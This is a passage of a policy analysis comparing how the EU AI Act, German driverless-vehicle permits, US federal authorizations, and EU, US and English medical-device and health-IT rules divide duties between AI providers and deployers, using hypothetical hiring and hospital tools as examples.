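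Such a safeguard is part of the product, so customers cannot ignore it as easily as a line in the terms of service. The draft has no comparable example for hiring, but M could train its chatbot to decline requests to rank applicants. Some recruiters would get around this, for instance by removing any mention of a job, but the exclusion would no longer depend entirely on customers reading the terms.

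It may also be unclear whether a customer is still using a system for its stated purpose. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose assistant. The human resources staff still rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates' skills and experience. Schnurr warns that a low threshold for treating this as a new, high-risk purpose could turn many ordinary customers into providers. But with a high threshold, the summaries could influence who gets a job even though no one has tested them for that use.

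AI agents raise a further difficulty because the whole approach assumes that some person or firm chose the use. An agent with access to a company's email and personnel files might begin screening applicants as a step in some larger task, though nobody deployed it for that. The Commission's draft covers groups of linked agents only if together they serve an *intended* high-risk purpose. Schnurr points out that the Act's rule on changes of purpose is poorly suited to systems whose purpose emerges from their own behaviour.

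### Should the provider choose the purpose?

One objection is that a provider who chooses the purpose also chooses its own duties. Schnurr calls the scope of the first assessment a "strategic choice" because it affects who will have to pay for later assessments. A vendor can pay more at the start for a broad assessment that spares its customers trouble later, or save money with a narrow one and leave customers to bear the risk if they go beyond the stated use.

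A provider of general-purpose AI can go further and exclude every high-risk use. M would then avoid the high-risk rules altogether while still earning money from recruiters who ignore the exclusion.

The reply is that nobody could say what to test without a purpose. V's figure of 6% counts only *suitable* applicants, and nobody can say who is suitable without knowing the job. The Act's requirements also depend on the purpose. Article 10 requires representative data, and which people the data should represent depends on whether the tool ranks cashiers in Belgium or surgeons in Spain. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which depends on what happens to people when the system is wrong.

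Schnurr points out that whether a later modification is substantial depends on the original assessment, and a general-purpose system outside the high-risk rules usually has no such assessment.

This reply shows that a test needs a purpose, but not that the provider alone should choose it. The law could, for example, require a provider that knows its product is widely used in hiring either to assess it for that use or to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Such a rule would have drawbacks. Providers might have to monitor what customers type into their chatbots, which would be bad for privacy, or they might avoid finding out how customers use their products.

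The market already limits the problem for a specialised vendor like V. V cannot exclude hiring from a tool that does nothing else, and if it states too narrow a purpose, R may buy from a competitor whose tool also covers the legal department. M is under much less pressure because its customers buy the chatbot for hundreds of tasks. It loses few sales by excluding hiring from its stated purpose, especially if the chatbot will still rank CVs for anyone who asks.

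## Who authorizes a particular deployment

V's declaration of conformity covers the CV tool for its intended purpose, but someone must still decide whether R should use it to fill forty shop jobs this spring. The law can leave that decision to the deployer alone, let the deployer decide but impose duties on it, or require permission from a public authority.

R alone decides whether to buy software that forecasts how much bread each shop will sell. General law still applies, but no rule prescribes how R must decide. At the other extreme, a company that wants to run driverless shuttles in a German town must wait for an official to approve the streets.

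For high-risk systems, the AI Act mostly takes the middle course. R must carry out a list of duties, but it can decide to use the tool without anyone's approval.

The Act makes an exception for police forces that use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a suspect. Under Article 26(10), they must request authorization, in advance or within 48 hours, from a judge or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to court review. If the request is refused, the police must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. They need no authorization for the initial identification of a possible suspect from objective facts directly linked to the offence. The judge or authority approves the use of the system in one investigation and does not examine whether the system works in general.

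### What Article 26 requires of a deployer

Article 26 lists the duties of everyone who deploys a high-risk system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reprints the text after this summer's amendments, which did not change the wording of Article 26.

R must take suitable technical and organisational measures to use the tool according to V's instructions. Suppose the instructions require a recruiter to read each CV before rejecting anyone. At three minutes per CV, the CVs for a vacancy with 200 applications take ten hours to read, too long for a store manager with one free afternoon. Because V has no say over R's staffing budget, R has to decide whether to pay for the extra hours, give the reading to a central team, or not use the tool for that vacancy.

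R must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not specify a qualification or a number of training hours, and R may decide how to organise the work. Authority is probably the easiest of the four to neglect. For example, an assistant whose boss wants the job filled by Friday may understand the tool but not feel able to override its ranking.

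The Act has a separate rule on general AI skills, which covers all AI systems and already applies. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) weakened it this summer. R must now take measures to support its staff's learning about AI, but no longer has to ensure that they know enough. The people who oversee a high-risk system will still have to be competent.

Article 26 requires R to ensure that input data is relevant and "sufficiently representative", but only as far as R controls the data. R doesn't write the applicants' CVs, but it designs the application form. If the form has room for only three previous jobs, the tool will assess a fifty-year-old on a small part of her career. The phrase "sufficiently representative" suits a data set better than a single CV. A sensible reading is that R should not give the tool CVs in languages or formats that V didn't design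 it for.

Once the tool is running, R must monitor it on the basis of V's instructions. If R has reason to think that the tool may endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it properly, R must withdraw its own authorization by suspending the tool, and must inform the market surveillance authority and either V or the distributor. But R can only act on problems it notices. If a shop never reads the bottom half of the ranking, it will never find a good applicant there, and the tool will appear from its records to work well.

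If R controls the tool's automatic logs, it must keep them for at least six months, or longer if the tool's purpose requires it. Data protection law may prevent R from keeping everything just in case. If the tool runs on V's servers, V probably controls the logs, so the two firms need to agree on who stores them and how R gets access.

Before using the tool at the workplace, R must inform workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it, such as a cashier who applies for a supervisor's job. R must also tell all applicants, including those from outside the company, that it is using a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them. Taylor Wessing's *EU AI Act*, a law firm's summary of deployers' duties, adds that affected people can ask the deployer for an explanation. A rejected applicant could ask R what part the ranking played, and R would need an answer even though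 V built the tool.

Public authorities must also register their use of a listed system, and they may not use the system if it is missing from the EU database. A private company like R has no duty to check the database. Article 26 doesn't require R to look for the CE marking either, although it would be careless to buy a high-risk tool without one.

The Act leaves much of this vague, and this summer's amendments now require the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a notice on a Cypriot website, lists guidance on deployers' obligations among the Commission's plans for 2026.

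### Who must assess the effect on fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment* before they first use a high-risk system. R is not one of them. The duty applies to these deployers:

- public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, for any listed use except critical infrastructure
- any deployer that uses AI to assess people's creditworthiness
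- any deployer that uses AI to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance

A town council that buys V's tool to hire gardeners must therefore do an assessment, but R can use the tool to hire gardeners for its garden centres without one. A bank must do an assessment for its credit-scoring system, but not for a CV tool unless the bank also provides public services. The article covers only the uses listed in Annex III, so it does not apply to a system that is high-risk solely because it is part of a regulated product, such as a scanner in a public hospital.

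The assessment has six parts. For V's tool, a town council might write:

| What Article 27 asks for | The council's answer |
|---|---|
| The process in which the council will use the system | Ranking applicants for outdoor jobs before interviews |
| Period and frequency of use | About thirty vacancies a year, for two years |
| Groups of people likely to be affected | All applicants, and particularly those with career breaks or little written Dutch |
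| Specific risks of harm to those groups | V reports that 15% of suitable applicants with career breaks land in the bottom half |
| Human oversight | Two named personnel officers read every CV |
| What happens if the harm occurs | The officers stop using the tool, and applicants can complain to the town clerk |

Most of the answers are about the council, and V could not have written them. The fourth answer depends on V's instructions for use, so if V never measured the error rate for people with career breaks, the council may not know there is a risk to describe.

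The council then sends its results to the market surveillance authority on a form that the EU's AI Office has to develop, but it doesn't have to wait for a reply. Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the council must abandon the plan. A council could describe a serious risk of discrimination, list some weak safeguards and start using the tool the next day without breaching Article 27, though it might well breach anti-discrimination law. The assessment is still useful because it makes somebody think about the applicants beforehand and leaves a document that others can later cite against the council.

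The council must do the assessment only for the first use, but must update it if the facts change. In similar cases, the council may rely on an earlier assessment or one the provider has already done. This summer, the European Parliament and Council also made it easier for deployers to refer to, or copy from, a *data protection impact assessment*, which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires for risky uses of personal data.

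R's exemption is hard to justify by the risk to applicants, because someone whom a tool wrongly rejects for a gardening job loses about as much whether the employer is a council or a shop. A better argument is that public bodies have special obligations towards citizens, who often cannot go elsewhere. Private employers also vastly outnumber councils, and many are small.

R will probably still have to do a data protection impact assessment. Under Article 26, R should use the information in V's instructions for this. If the assessment finds a high risk that R cannot reduce, the GDPR requires R to consult the data protection authority before starting the processing. The authority can then advise R or forbid the processing, so for a few deployments this consultation is close to asking for permission.

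### Before R switches the tool on

R doesn't have to repeat V's tests, inspect the technical documentation or carry out a conformity assessment. Its remaining responsibilities mostly concern its own shops.

| Question | What V supplies | What R has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Does the tool suit these jobs? | The intended purpose, and error rates on sample CVs | Whether each vacancy falls within that purpose |
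| Will someone catch its mistakes? | An override button and a warning on the screen | Who reads the CVs, with how much time and authority |
| Are the CVs fit to rank? | The languages and formats the tool can handle | The application form, and what to do with paper CVs |
| Can someone trace a bad decision? | Automatic logs | Who keeps the logs, and for how long |
| Do people know about the tool? | A description of how the scores work | Notices to applicants, workers and their representatives |

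None of this requires R to test the tool on its own applicants. R could do so fairly cheaply by running the tool on 200 old applications and checking how it would have rated the people R hired. The test would expose gross errors, though it would be imperfect because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. This summer the European Parliament and Council also extended V's permission to use sensitive data when looking for bias to deployers. R would need somebody able to run such a test, and many deployers may not have anyone who can.

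The Act also does not require anyone at R to sign a decision to deploy the tool. The head of personnel might approve it in a meeting, or R might start a free trial in three shops and never end it. If the ranking later turns out to be unfair, an investigator may find that nobody at R decided the tool was good enough.

R's duties may start later than December 2027, because the exemption for unchanged systems already on the market covers "operators", which includes deployers. While V's old version is exempt, R has no Article 26 duties for it, and rejected applicants may have to rely on data protection and anti-discrimination law.

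### Two permits for a driverless vehicle in Germany

German law separates approval of a driverless vehicle from approval of the roads on which it may drive itself. The Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr (the federal transport ministry) set out the rules in a regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), which lawmakers last amended in May 2026. The rules apply to vehicles that can drive without a human driver within a defined area.

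Suppose a bus company wants to run ten driverless shuttles between a railway station and a hospital. The shuttles' manufacturer first applies for a vehicle permit from Germany's Federal Motor Transport Authority (KBA). It submits a safety concept, a cybersecurity concept, an operating manual and a catalogue of test scenarios. It must also show that the shuttle can cope with likely road conditions that no test can reproduce. The KBA checks the documents and examines a vehicle to see whether the manufacturer has built in the cybersecurity measures it described. The manufacturer may not sell the shuttle without this permit.

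The bus company, as the vehicle's "keeper" (roughly the deployer in the AI Act), then applies for approval of the *operating area*. It draws the area on a digital map and describes the purpose and conditions of the service. It must prove that someone can switch off the self-driving function at any time, anywhere in the area, and declare that it has the necessary staff and equipment. The application also includes the vehicle permit and criminal-record certificates for key staff.

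An authority of the federal state usually decides, after consulting the local council. On federal motorways, the decision belongs to a federally owned company. The authority has to find four things before it can call the area suitable:

- According to the vehicle permit, the shuttle can handle the driving in this area by itself.
- The roads meet the technical requirements in the permit.
- The service will not disrupt traffic, and will not endanger people significantly more than ordinary local traffic does.
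- No other public interest, such as protection from noise, stands in the way.

The vehicle permit therefore serves much the same purpose as V's instructions for use. State officials compare the shuttle's documented abilities with the streets on the map, without repeating the manufacturer's crash-avoidance tests. A paper published by the Bundestag notes that the permit must contain all the technical details state authorities need about the vehicle's performance. If the permit omits how the shuttle performs on steep hills, an official in a hilly town cannot tell from it whether the shuttle suits the streets there.

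The regulation is much more specific about people than the AI Act, where Article 26 requires R only to find someone competent. A *technical supervisor* must watch over the shuttles and must have an engineering degree or a similar technical qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. The bus company must check each vehicle daily, beginning with a test drive, and give it a full inspection every 90 days.

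The service must stop if either permit is revoked or suspended. The KBA must revoke the vehicle permit if, for example, the manufacturer concealed important data or the shuttle no longer meets the requirements, and it can suspend the permit while it investigates. Either step stops every vehicle under that permit. The state authority must revoke its approval, which stops only the local service, if the company uses the self-driving function outside the approved area, no longer has qualified staff or can no longer switch the function off remotely. The authority can also suspend its approval because of a temporary problem with the roads. If roadworks covered the lane markings outside the hospital, the shuttles might have to stop until the company showed that they could still drive safely.

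### A signature for every federal computer system

A US federal agency also makes a separate decision about each deployment, but one of its own senior officials makes that decision. The official must grant an *authorization to operate* before the agency runs an information system. The National Institute of Standards and Technology describes the procedure in *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018).

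Suppose a federal agency wants to use V's tool to hire park rangers. Its staff first work out how much damage a leak, an alteration or an outage would cause. They choose security and privacy controls to match, put them in place, and have assessors check whether they work. The authorizing official then receives the security and privacy plans, the assessors' report, and a list of unsolved problems with dates for fixing them.

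The official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Staff can prepare everything else, but the official may not delegate the decision or the signature. The official can attach conditions to the authorization, set an expiry date or refuse it, and can later rescind it if the agency violates those conditions or federal policy.

If V runs the tool on its own servers, the agency can reuse evidence from an earlier review of the same service. The agency's official must still accept the risk of using the service for this agency's data and purposes. R is in a similar position with V's CE marking, except that the law does not require a named person at R to accept the risk.

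An authorization to operate mainly covers security and privacy. A CV tool could pass the assessment with no unresolved problems and still rank applicants badly, because the assessors checked who could read the CVs and not whether the ranking was good.

The White House's Office of Management and Budget fills that gap with separate AI rules. Its memorandum *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) requires extra safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that screening applicants for federal jobs is high-impact.

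For such a tool, the agency must test before deployment and write an impact assessment that covers the purpose, data, likely effects and costs. Someone in the agency who did not work on the project must review it, and an official must accept the remaining risk. The agency must then monitor the tool, train its operators, keep humans accountable, offer people a way to appeal, and seek feedback from users and the public. It had until April 2026 to put these practices in place.

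The testing rule requires more than Article 26 does. An agency that cannot see a vendor's model or data must still test the tool, for example by sending it queries and examining the answers. The agency could not simply accept V's 6% error rate, though R may.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular use by finding in writing that the safeguard would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The officer must report the waiver to the budget office. An agency that cannot meet the requirements and has no waiver must stop using the tool.

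### What a second permission is worth

The three arrangements differ most in who has to say yes.

| | EU: R and the CV tool | Germany: operating area | US: federal agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | R, with no required signature | Usually a state authority | A senior official of the agency |
| Main evidence | V's instructions and R's own arrangements | Vehicle permit, map, operating conditions, staff records | Security and privacy assessment; for high-impact AI, also tests and an impact assessment |
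| How it ends | R must suspend use if it suspects a risk | The authority revokes or suspends its approval | The official rescinds the authorization, or the agency stops using non-compliant AI |

The German procedure involves someone who knows the area and does not profit from the service. A shuttle may be designed to stop when it meets a situation it can't handle, and stopping may be the safest choice in nearly every test. But a shuttle stopped on the only road to a hospital's emergency entrance could block an ambulance. The manufacturer cannot foresee every such road, and the bus company may be too optimistic about its own route, but a local official might spot the problem on the map.

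Industry considers the local approval process too burdensome. Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, complains in its position paper *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) that local authorities interpret the rules differently, take a long time and sometimes have experts re-examine abilities that the KBA has already approved. A company that wants to add a neighbouring street to its operating area may not know whether it needs a full new assessment. If the area changes, the company may also have to update the registration document of every vehicle in its fleet.

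Bitkom wants the local check to cover only the roads, and it would like the KBA to eventually grant both permits. It also wants to delete the finding that the service will not endanger people in the area, arguing that the KBA has already considered danger when approving the vehicle.

Bitkom is right that testing the same brakes twice is unnecessary, and a short procedure for adding a similar street seems sensible. But deleting the finding on local danger would go too far. The KBA considers danger in general, so it could miss a danger that exists in only one place, such as the blocked ambulance. Moving both decisions to the KBA would make them more consistent, but its officials would then have to learn about emergency entrances in towns they may not know.

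It is less clear whether the second permit is what slows companies down. Bitkom says that driverless services in Germany are stuck between testing and regular operation, and recent projects in Hamburg were still tests. Hochbahn's *Meilenstein* (2025), an announcement by the city's transit company, reports that the manufacturer HOLON had received a nationwide testing permit for its shuttle. In July, MOIA, a company that develops self-driving services, let selected Hamburg residents book rides as part of a test (MOIA 2026). The KBA issues testing permits, normally for up to four years, but they require a technical supervisor on the spot, which removes much of the saving from having no driver. Companies may still be using testing permits because local approval is slow or because their vehicles are not ready for a regular permit.

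Few figures on the cost are available. A government memorandum printed by the Bundesrat (2022) put the extra federal spending at about €1.2 million a year, including six new posts at the KBA. That is small for a national transport policy, but it excludes costs to the states, which do most of the work on operating areas, and to the companies, which also lose income while they wait.

The same arrangement would be much harder to run for CV tools. If 20,000 employers used one and an official spent two working days on each employer's application, the job would take about 180 full-time officials. They would also have less to inspect. Officials can examine a road in advance, but they can't check R's promise that managers will read every CV until the managers start work. There is also usually time to stop a tool that ranks badly and reconsider some job applications, unlike when a shuttle hits a pedestrian.

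Prior permission is therefore easiest to defend where the site strongly affects the risk, an official can examine the site beforehand, and a mistake may kill someone. For employers like R, the American signature seems a better model. The EU could require a named manager to record which jobs the tool will rank applicants for, who will read the CVs, how R has tested the tool locally, and why the remaining errors are acceptable. A rejected applicant's lawyer would then at least know whom to question. Hospitals that write safety cases for clinical software already do something similar, and preparing the record might take a company of R's size a few days.

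## How medical device rules divide the work

Hospitals have dealt with this division for much longer than employers like R. The main EU law on their equipment is the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, which has applied since May 2021. A related regulation covers laboratory tests on samples such as blood.

Suppose a company, S, sells software that examines head CT scans and alerts a doctor to a probable stroke. A hospital, H, wants to use it in its emergency department.

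### What the manufacturer must show

S is a *manufacturer*, the regulation's word for a provider, and it begins by stating an intended purpose. It might choose "detecting blocked large arteries in adults' brain scans, to help a radiologist who reads every scan". S must then carry out a *clinical evaluation*, which means collecting and assessing clinical data to show that the software is safe and useful when people use it as S intends. EU guidance divides this work into three questions for software:

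- Do the signs that the software looks for really indicate a stroke?
- Does the software find those signs reliably on scans it has not seen before?
- Are the results clinically useful for the patients S has in mind?

To answer the third question, S must show that its software's benefit to patients outweighs the remaining risk. This goes further than what V must show about its CV tool, which is that the tool is accurate enough, not that applicants are better off for it. If S's software detects strokes accurately but only after the radiologist has seen them, patients benefit little from it.

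S can run its own clinical study, use published research or, under strict conditions, rely on data about an equivalent device. After the sale it must keep collecting information about how the software performs and update the evaluation. Most of that information comes from hospitals, so S depends on H to notice and report errors.

The regulation sorts devices by risk into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment normally belongs in class IIa or higher, so S, unlike V, cannot simply sign its own declaration. A notified body must audit S's quality management system, examine the technical documentation and issue a certificate, which is valid for at most five years. The notified body also audits S at least once a year.

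No one learns much about H from this. The notified body has not looked at H's scanners and does not know whether H has a radiologist on duty overnight. If H has none, the alert may go to a junior doctor who treats it as a diagnosis, although S tested the software as an aid to a specialist.

S must first design each such risk out as far as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms, and only then rely on safety information such as warnings in the manual. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), a committee of national authorities chaired by the European Commission, applies this order to human oversight of AI. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' summary, *MDCG published new guidance on the interplay between the MDR & IVDR*, the group treats oversight as one more way to control a risk, and says software should prevent a human from intervening if interrupting robotic surgery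 at a critical moment would put the patient in more danger.

### The hospital is the deployer, and the radiologist is the user

The European Commission announced that guidance, MDCG 2025-6, in June 2025. It answers questions about how the device rules fit with the AI Act. It isn't legally binding, and its dates for the Act's high-risk rules are now a year too early, but it settles a confusing point of vocabulary.

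MDCG (2025) equates the "manufacturer" of device law with the "provider" of the AI Act. Hogan Lovells reports that the group rejects equating device law's "user" with the AI Act's "deployer". A user is any healthcare professional or lay person who uses a device, whereas a deployer is often an organisation.

At H, the radiologist who reads the alert is the user and the hospital is the deployer. A doctor who runs her own practice can be both. A patient who photographs a mole with a diagnostic app at home is a user but not a deployer, because her use is private.

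The distinction matters because the Medical Device Regulation mostly regulates the people who make and sell devices. It leaves how H organises its night shift largely to national health law and professional rules. Article 26 of the AI Act will add duties for H as an organisation. If "user" meant "deployer", each radiologist would personally have to keep the software's logs and appoint someone to oversee it.

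Whether a device is high-risk under the AI Act also depends on the device rules. S's software is high-risk because it needs a notified body, but most class I software is not. Hogan Lovells notes that high-risk status does not, in turn, move a device into a higher class under device law.

### Devices that a hospital makes for itself

Article 5(5) of the Medical Device Regulation lets a hospital make a device for its own patients without a notified body or a CE marking. Suppose H's data team builds a program that predicts which intensive-care patients will develop kidney failure. H must still meet the regulation's general safety and performance requirements, and it must also do the following:

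- work under a suitable quality management system and document the design
- explain why no equivalent device on the market would meet its patients' needs as well
- publish a declaration with details of the device
- review experience from clinical use and correct any problems
- keep the device within its own legal entity and not make it on an industrial scale

The exemption makes good sense because H is both maker and deployer. The program's developers can ask a nurse in person why she ignores it, and they built it with records of the kind of patients who will depend on it. Both advantages would disappear if H gave the program to a hospital in another city, which is a reason to limit the exemption to one institution. The exemption's weakness is that nobody outside H has to examine the evidence before doctors start using the program.

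According to MDCG's guidance, such in-house devices are not high-risk under the AI Act's product route unless a notified body assesses them. They could still be high-risk if they are used for a purpose the Act lists, such as ranking emergency patients by urgency. H would then probably have a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

Language models make it easy to create such a device by accident. A doctor at H might write instructions for M's chatbot to calculate chemotherapy doses from patients' records. The *Snitem* ruling suggests that software with this function has a medical purpose, so H may have become the maker of an in-house device without anyone in management deciding to. H would then have to document the design of a device whose main component it cannot inspect. It would also have to explain why a certified dose calculator would not be enough, which seems hard.

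### Changing the purpose of someone else's device

Article 16 of the regulation places the manufacturer's obligations on anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market or modifies it in a way that may affect its compliance. The same applies to anyone who sells a device under their own name, unless an agreement keeps the original manufacturer on the label.

Suppose a distributor advertises S's stroke software for finding brain tumours. S never tested the software on tumours and has no reason to take responsibility for that use. The distributor needs its own clinical evaluation and certificate, which may be difficult to obtain because S has no general duty to share its technical documentation.

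It is less clear when a *hospital* has changed the software's purpose. If a doctor runs the software once on a fifteen-year-old's scan because no other specialist is available, most lawyers would call this a medical decision, governed by national law. If H adopts a written policy of running it on every child's scan, that looks much more like giving the software a new purpose. The regulation sets no threshold for how many children's scans amount to a new purpose.

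### American doctors can go beyond the stated use

In the United States, a public authority, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), does the work that the EU gives to notified bodies. Most AI devices reach the market through FDA *clearance*, which requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already lawfully on sale. New kinds of device and the riskiest ones go through other procedures. In each case, the FDA reviews the device for an intended use, much as a European assessor would.

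The FDA does not regulate the practice of medicine. Federal law prevents it from interfering when a health practitioner uses a lawfully marketed device for any condition within a legitimate relationship with a patient. An American doctor may therefore use S's software on a fifteen-year-old even if the FDA cleared it only for adults. But S may not advertise the software to children's hospitals until the FDA clears it for children.

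Congress left doctors this freedom because companies seldom pay for studies in children or in people with rare diseases, and a doctor with a dying patient cannot wait for one. But the doctor may have no idea how often the device fails in such patients, and nobody is required to find out. This is a greater problem with software than with a surgical clamp. A surgeon can see that a clamp is too large for a child's artery, but software that misses a stroke shows the doctor the same result as it would for a healthy brain.

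The legal protection also assumes that a practitioner is making a decision about a patient. That decision is harder to identify if a hospital's computer system automatically sends every child's scan to the software. The hospital may have made the choice months earlier, when a technician selected that option in the settings.

A 2021 FDA rule also gives manufacturers some protection. Under it, the agency will not treat a company as intending a new use of its cleared device solely because the company knows that doctors use the device that way. M is in a similar position in the EU if it has excluded hiring as a use and merely knows that customers ignore the exclusion.

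For language-model tools, the main document is the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support software, which it revised in January 2026. The guidance has no separate category for language models. It applies four conditions from a 2016 law, and software that meets all of them is not a medical device:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals from a laboratory test or a sensor.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
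- It supports a health professional, as opposed to a patient.
- The professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations and does not have to rely mainly on the software.

S's software fails the first condition because it analyses scans. A chatbot that tells patients whether their chest pain needs an ambulance fails the third. A tool that reads a patient's record and suggests antibiotics to a doctor, citing guidelines, could meet all four conditions and reach hospitals without FDA review.

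The last condition is hard to apply to a language model. The model can produce a fluent reason for almost any recommendation, and that reason may have little to do with how it reached the recommendation. A doctor can compare the reason with the guideline, but if the model overlooked a penicillin allergy on page forty of the record, its explanation will not mention the allergy.

Before the January revision, the FDA regarded software as a device if it gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options. The agency now does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. More tools may therefore reach hospitals without clearance, and federal device law does not require hospitals to test them before use.

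### England asks for two safety cases

England's National Health Service (NHS) addresses this problem with a pair of standards, one for the maker of a health IT system and one for the organisation that deploys it. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) explains them to NHS organisations that buy software.

Under DCB0129, the maker identifies how its product could harm patients, reduces the risks to an acceptable level and writes a *clinical safety case report*, which sets out the argument and evidence that the product is safe enough. Under DCB0160, the deploying organisation does the same for the product's use on its own wards, with its own staff and other computer systems. Each must appoint a *clinical safety officer*, a clinician trained in risk management, to review the work.

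*Transferred risk controls* connect the two documents. These are precautions that the maker's argument relies on but only the deployer can take.

Suppose a vendor sells a tool that listens to hospital appointments and drafts a letter to the patient's family doctor. A rheumatologist tells a patient to take 10 milligrams of methotrexate, a common arthritis drug, once a week, but the draft says once a day. The family doctor follows the letter. Patients who take the weekly dose every day can die.

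The vendor's team enters this hazard in its *hazard log*, the working list behind the safety case, and records what could cause the error, how bad the harm could be and how likely it is. The team then changes the product. It might make the tool highlight every dose in the draft, link each one to the matching moment of the recording, and compare it with the hospital's electronic prescriptions. If tests still show some wrong doses, the vendor cannot remove the remaining risk by itself, because the last check is a doctor reading the letter, so it transfers that control to the hospital.

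| | Vendor, under DCB0129 | Hospital, under DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible causes | Background noise; the model swaps "weekly" for "daily" | Doctors sign letters in batches at the end of the day; temporary staff have had no training |
| Controls | Highlighted doses, links to the recording, comparison with prescriptions | Doctors check each dose before the patient leaves; only trained staff get a login |
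| Evidence | Error rates in simulated appointments | A trial in one clinic, and an audit of signed letters |
| Left over | The doctor must check every dose, and the hospital must connect its prescribing system | Some errors that a careful doctor misses |

The hospital's safety officer reads the vendor's report and checks each transferred control. If the rheumatology clinic still prescribes on paper, the tool has nothing to compare its doses with, so the clinic lacks one of the controls behind the vendor's argument. The hospital then cannot just adopt the vendor's conclusion that the risk is acceptable. It can have a pharmacist check all letters that mention methotrexate, wait until the clinic has electronic prescriptions, or not use the tool there.

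A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the clinic. If the tool gets a dose wrong in 2 of every 1,000 letters and the clinic sends 5,000 letters a year, it will produce ten wrong drafts a year. Doctors who catch nine in ten errors will send out about one wrong letter a year, while hurried doctors who catch half will send out five, even though the software and the vendor's safety case are the same.

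The NHS's usual risk matrix converts such estimates into a rating from 1 to 5. A hazard that could kill one patient gets a 4 if its likelihood is high, a 3 if it is low and a 2 if it is very low. A 4 rules out deployment until someone reduces the risk, and a 3 is acceptable only if further reduction is impractical. The vendor and the hospital may rate the same hazard differently and both be right.

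An English hospital learns much more from its supplier than R learns from V. It has a right to the vendor's safety case report, including the hazards, the controls and the reasons for accepting the remaining risks. Shahidipour contrasts this with ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Manufacturers can keep their ISO 14971 files private and need to tell customers only about the residual risks, for instance in the instructions for use. Under the AI Act, R is in roughly the same position as those customers.

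### Gaps in the English standards

Shahidipour explains that the standards apply to medical device software that is part of a health IT system, such as a drug interaction checker in a prescribing system. They don't apply to software inside a physical device, such as an insulin pump, or to standalone medical software outside a health IT system. S's stroke software might fall in that last group. If so, an English hospital would have no right under DCB0129 to a safety case for it, even though the software is far more dangerous than most hospital IT.

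The letter-writing tool has the opposite problem, because no device assessor will look at it. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's device regulator, recently said voice tools are not medical devices if their makers intend them solely for transcribing, summarising or drafting letters for a clinician to review. The two safety cases may therefore be the only systematic examination of whether the tool could hurt anyone.

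They are also not strictly compulsory. The legal duty at present is only to "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although Shahidipour calls DCB0160 a mandatory step for new health IT in the NHS. Parliament has created stronger powers. Since July 2025, the law has provided for information standards that health bodies "must comply" with, and since February 2026 such standards have been able to bind IT suppliers too. NHS England expects future versions of the two standards to use these powers.

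The standards date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018. NHS England is reviewing them and held 11 focus groups between January and July 2025 with manufacturers, care providers, clinical safety officers and other experts. All the groups wanted to keep mandatory requirements, and they found no existing standard that could replace the two. The participants already work with the standards, and many have built careers on them, so their support is less informative than their criticisms. They said that the standards lacked rules on AI governance, interactions between complex systems and current methods of software development, and that monitoring after deployment was too weak. They also consistently said that the means of enforcing compliance were insufficient.

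Participants widely supported a tiered approach, with stricter requirements for riskier systems. This would help small organisations in particular. A large hospital can employ several safety officers, but a family practice with four doctors is unlikely to write a thoughtful safety case for every program it buys, and may just copy the vendor's text. The NHS England review had not yet led to revised standards when its consultation material came out. Some changes will require longer work with suppliers and professional bodies.

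### Learner plates for AI models

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, an independent body that the MHRA set up in September 2025, published a broader set of proposals on 10 September 2026. It had gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the best-known proposal is *staged authorisation*, which the announcement compares to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. Hospitals would first use a new AI model under close supervision and tight restrictions. If it proved safe and effective there, the MHRA could give it a fuller authorisation.

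HTN, a health technology news site, adds that the early stage could involve partnerships with healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI. Permission to supply the product would then depend at first on who was using it. S's certificate is equally valid in a university hospital and a one-doctor clinic under the EU's device rules, but S might have to begin with the university hospital under the Commission's plan.

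This is a sensible response, because a regulator cannot learn from a test file how tired doctors will react to an AI model's advice, and refusing every product it was unsure about would block useful ones. But the hospitals that qualify first are likely to have the best staff and computer systems, so their results may overstate how well the product would work elsewhere. Patients in those hospitals would also take on risks from a product that the regulator was not yet willing to authorise fully. They ought to know this, and the Commission recommends more openness about when AI is part of someone's care.

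Several other recommendations concern the division of work between maker and hospital:

- Contracts should set out the risk controls and regulatory commitments of both sides.
- The health departments should develop a toolbox with which hospitals can assess their own readiness.
- The MHRA should have stronger enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers.
- AI devices should be under continuous monitoring throughout their working life, and the MHRA should be able to authorise planned changes in advance.

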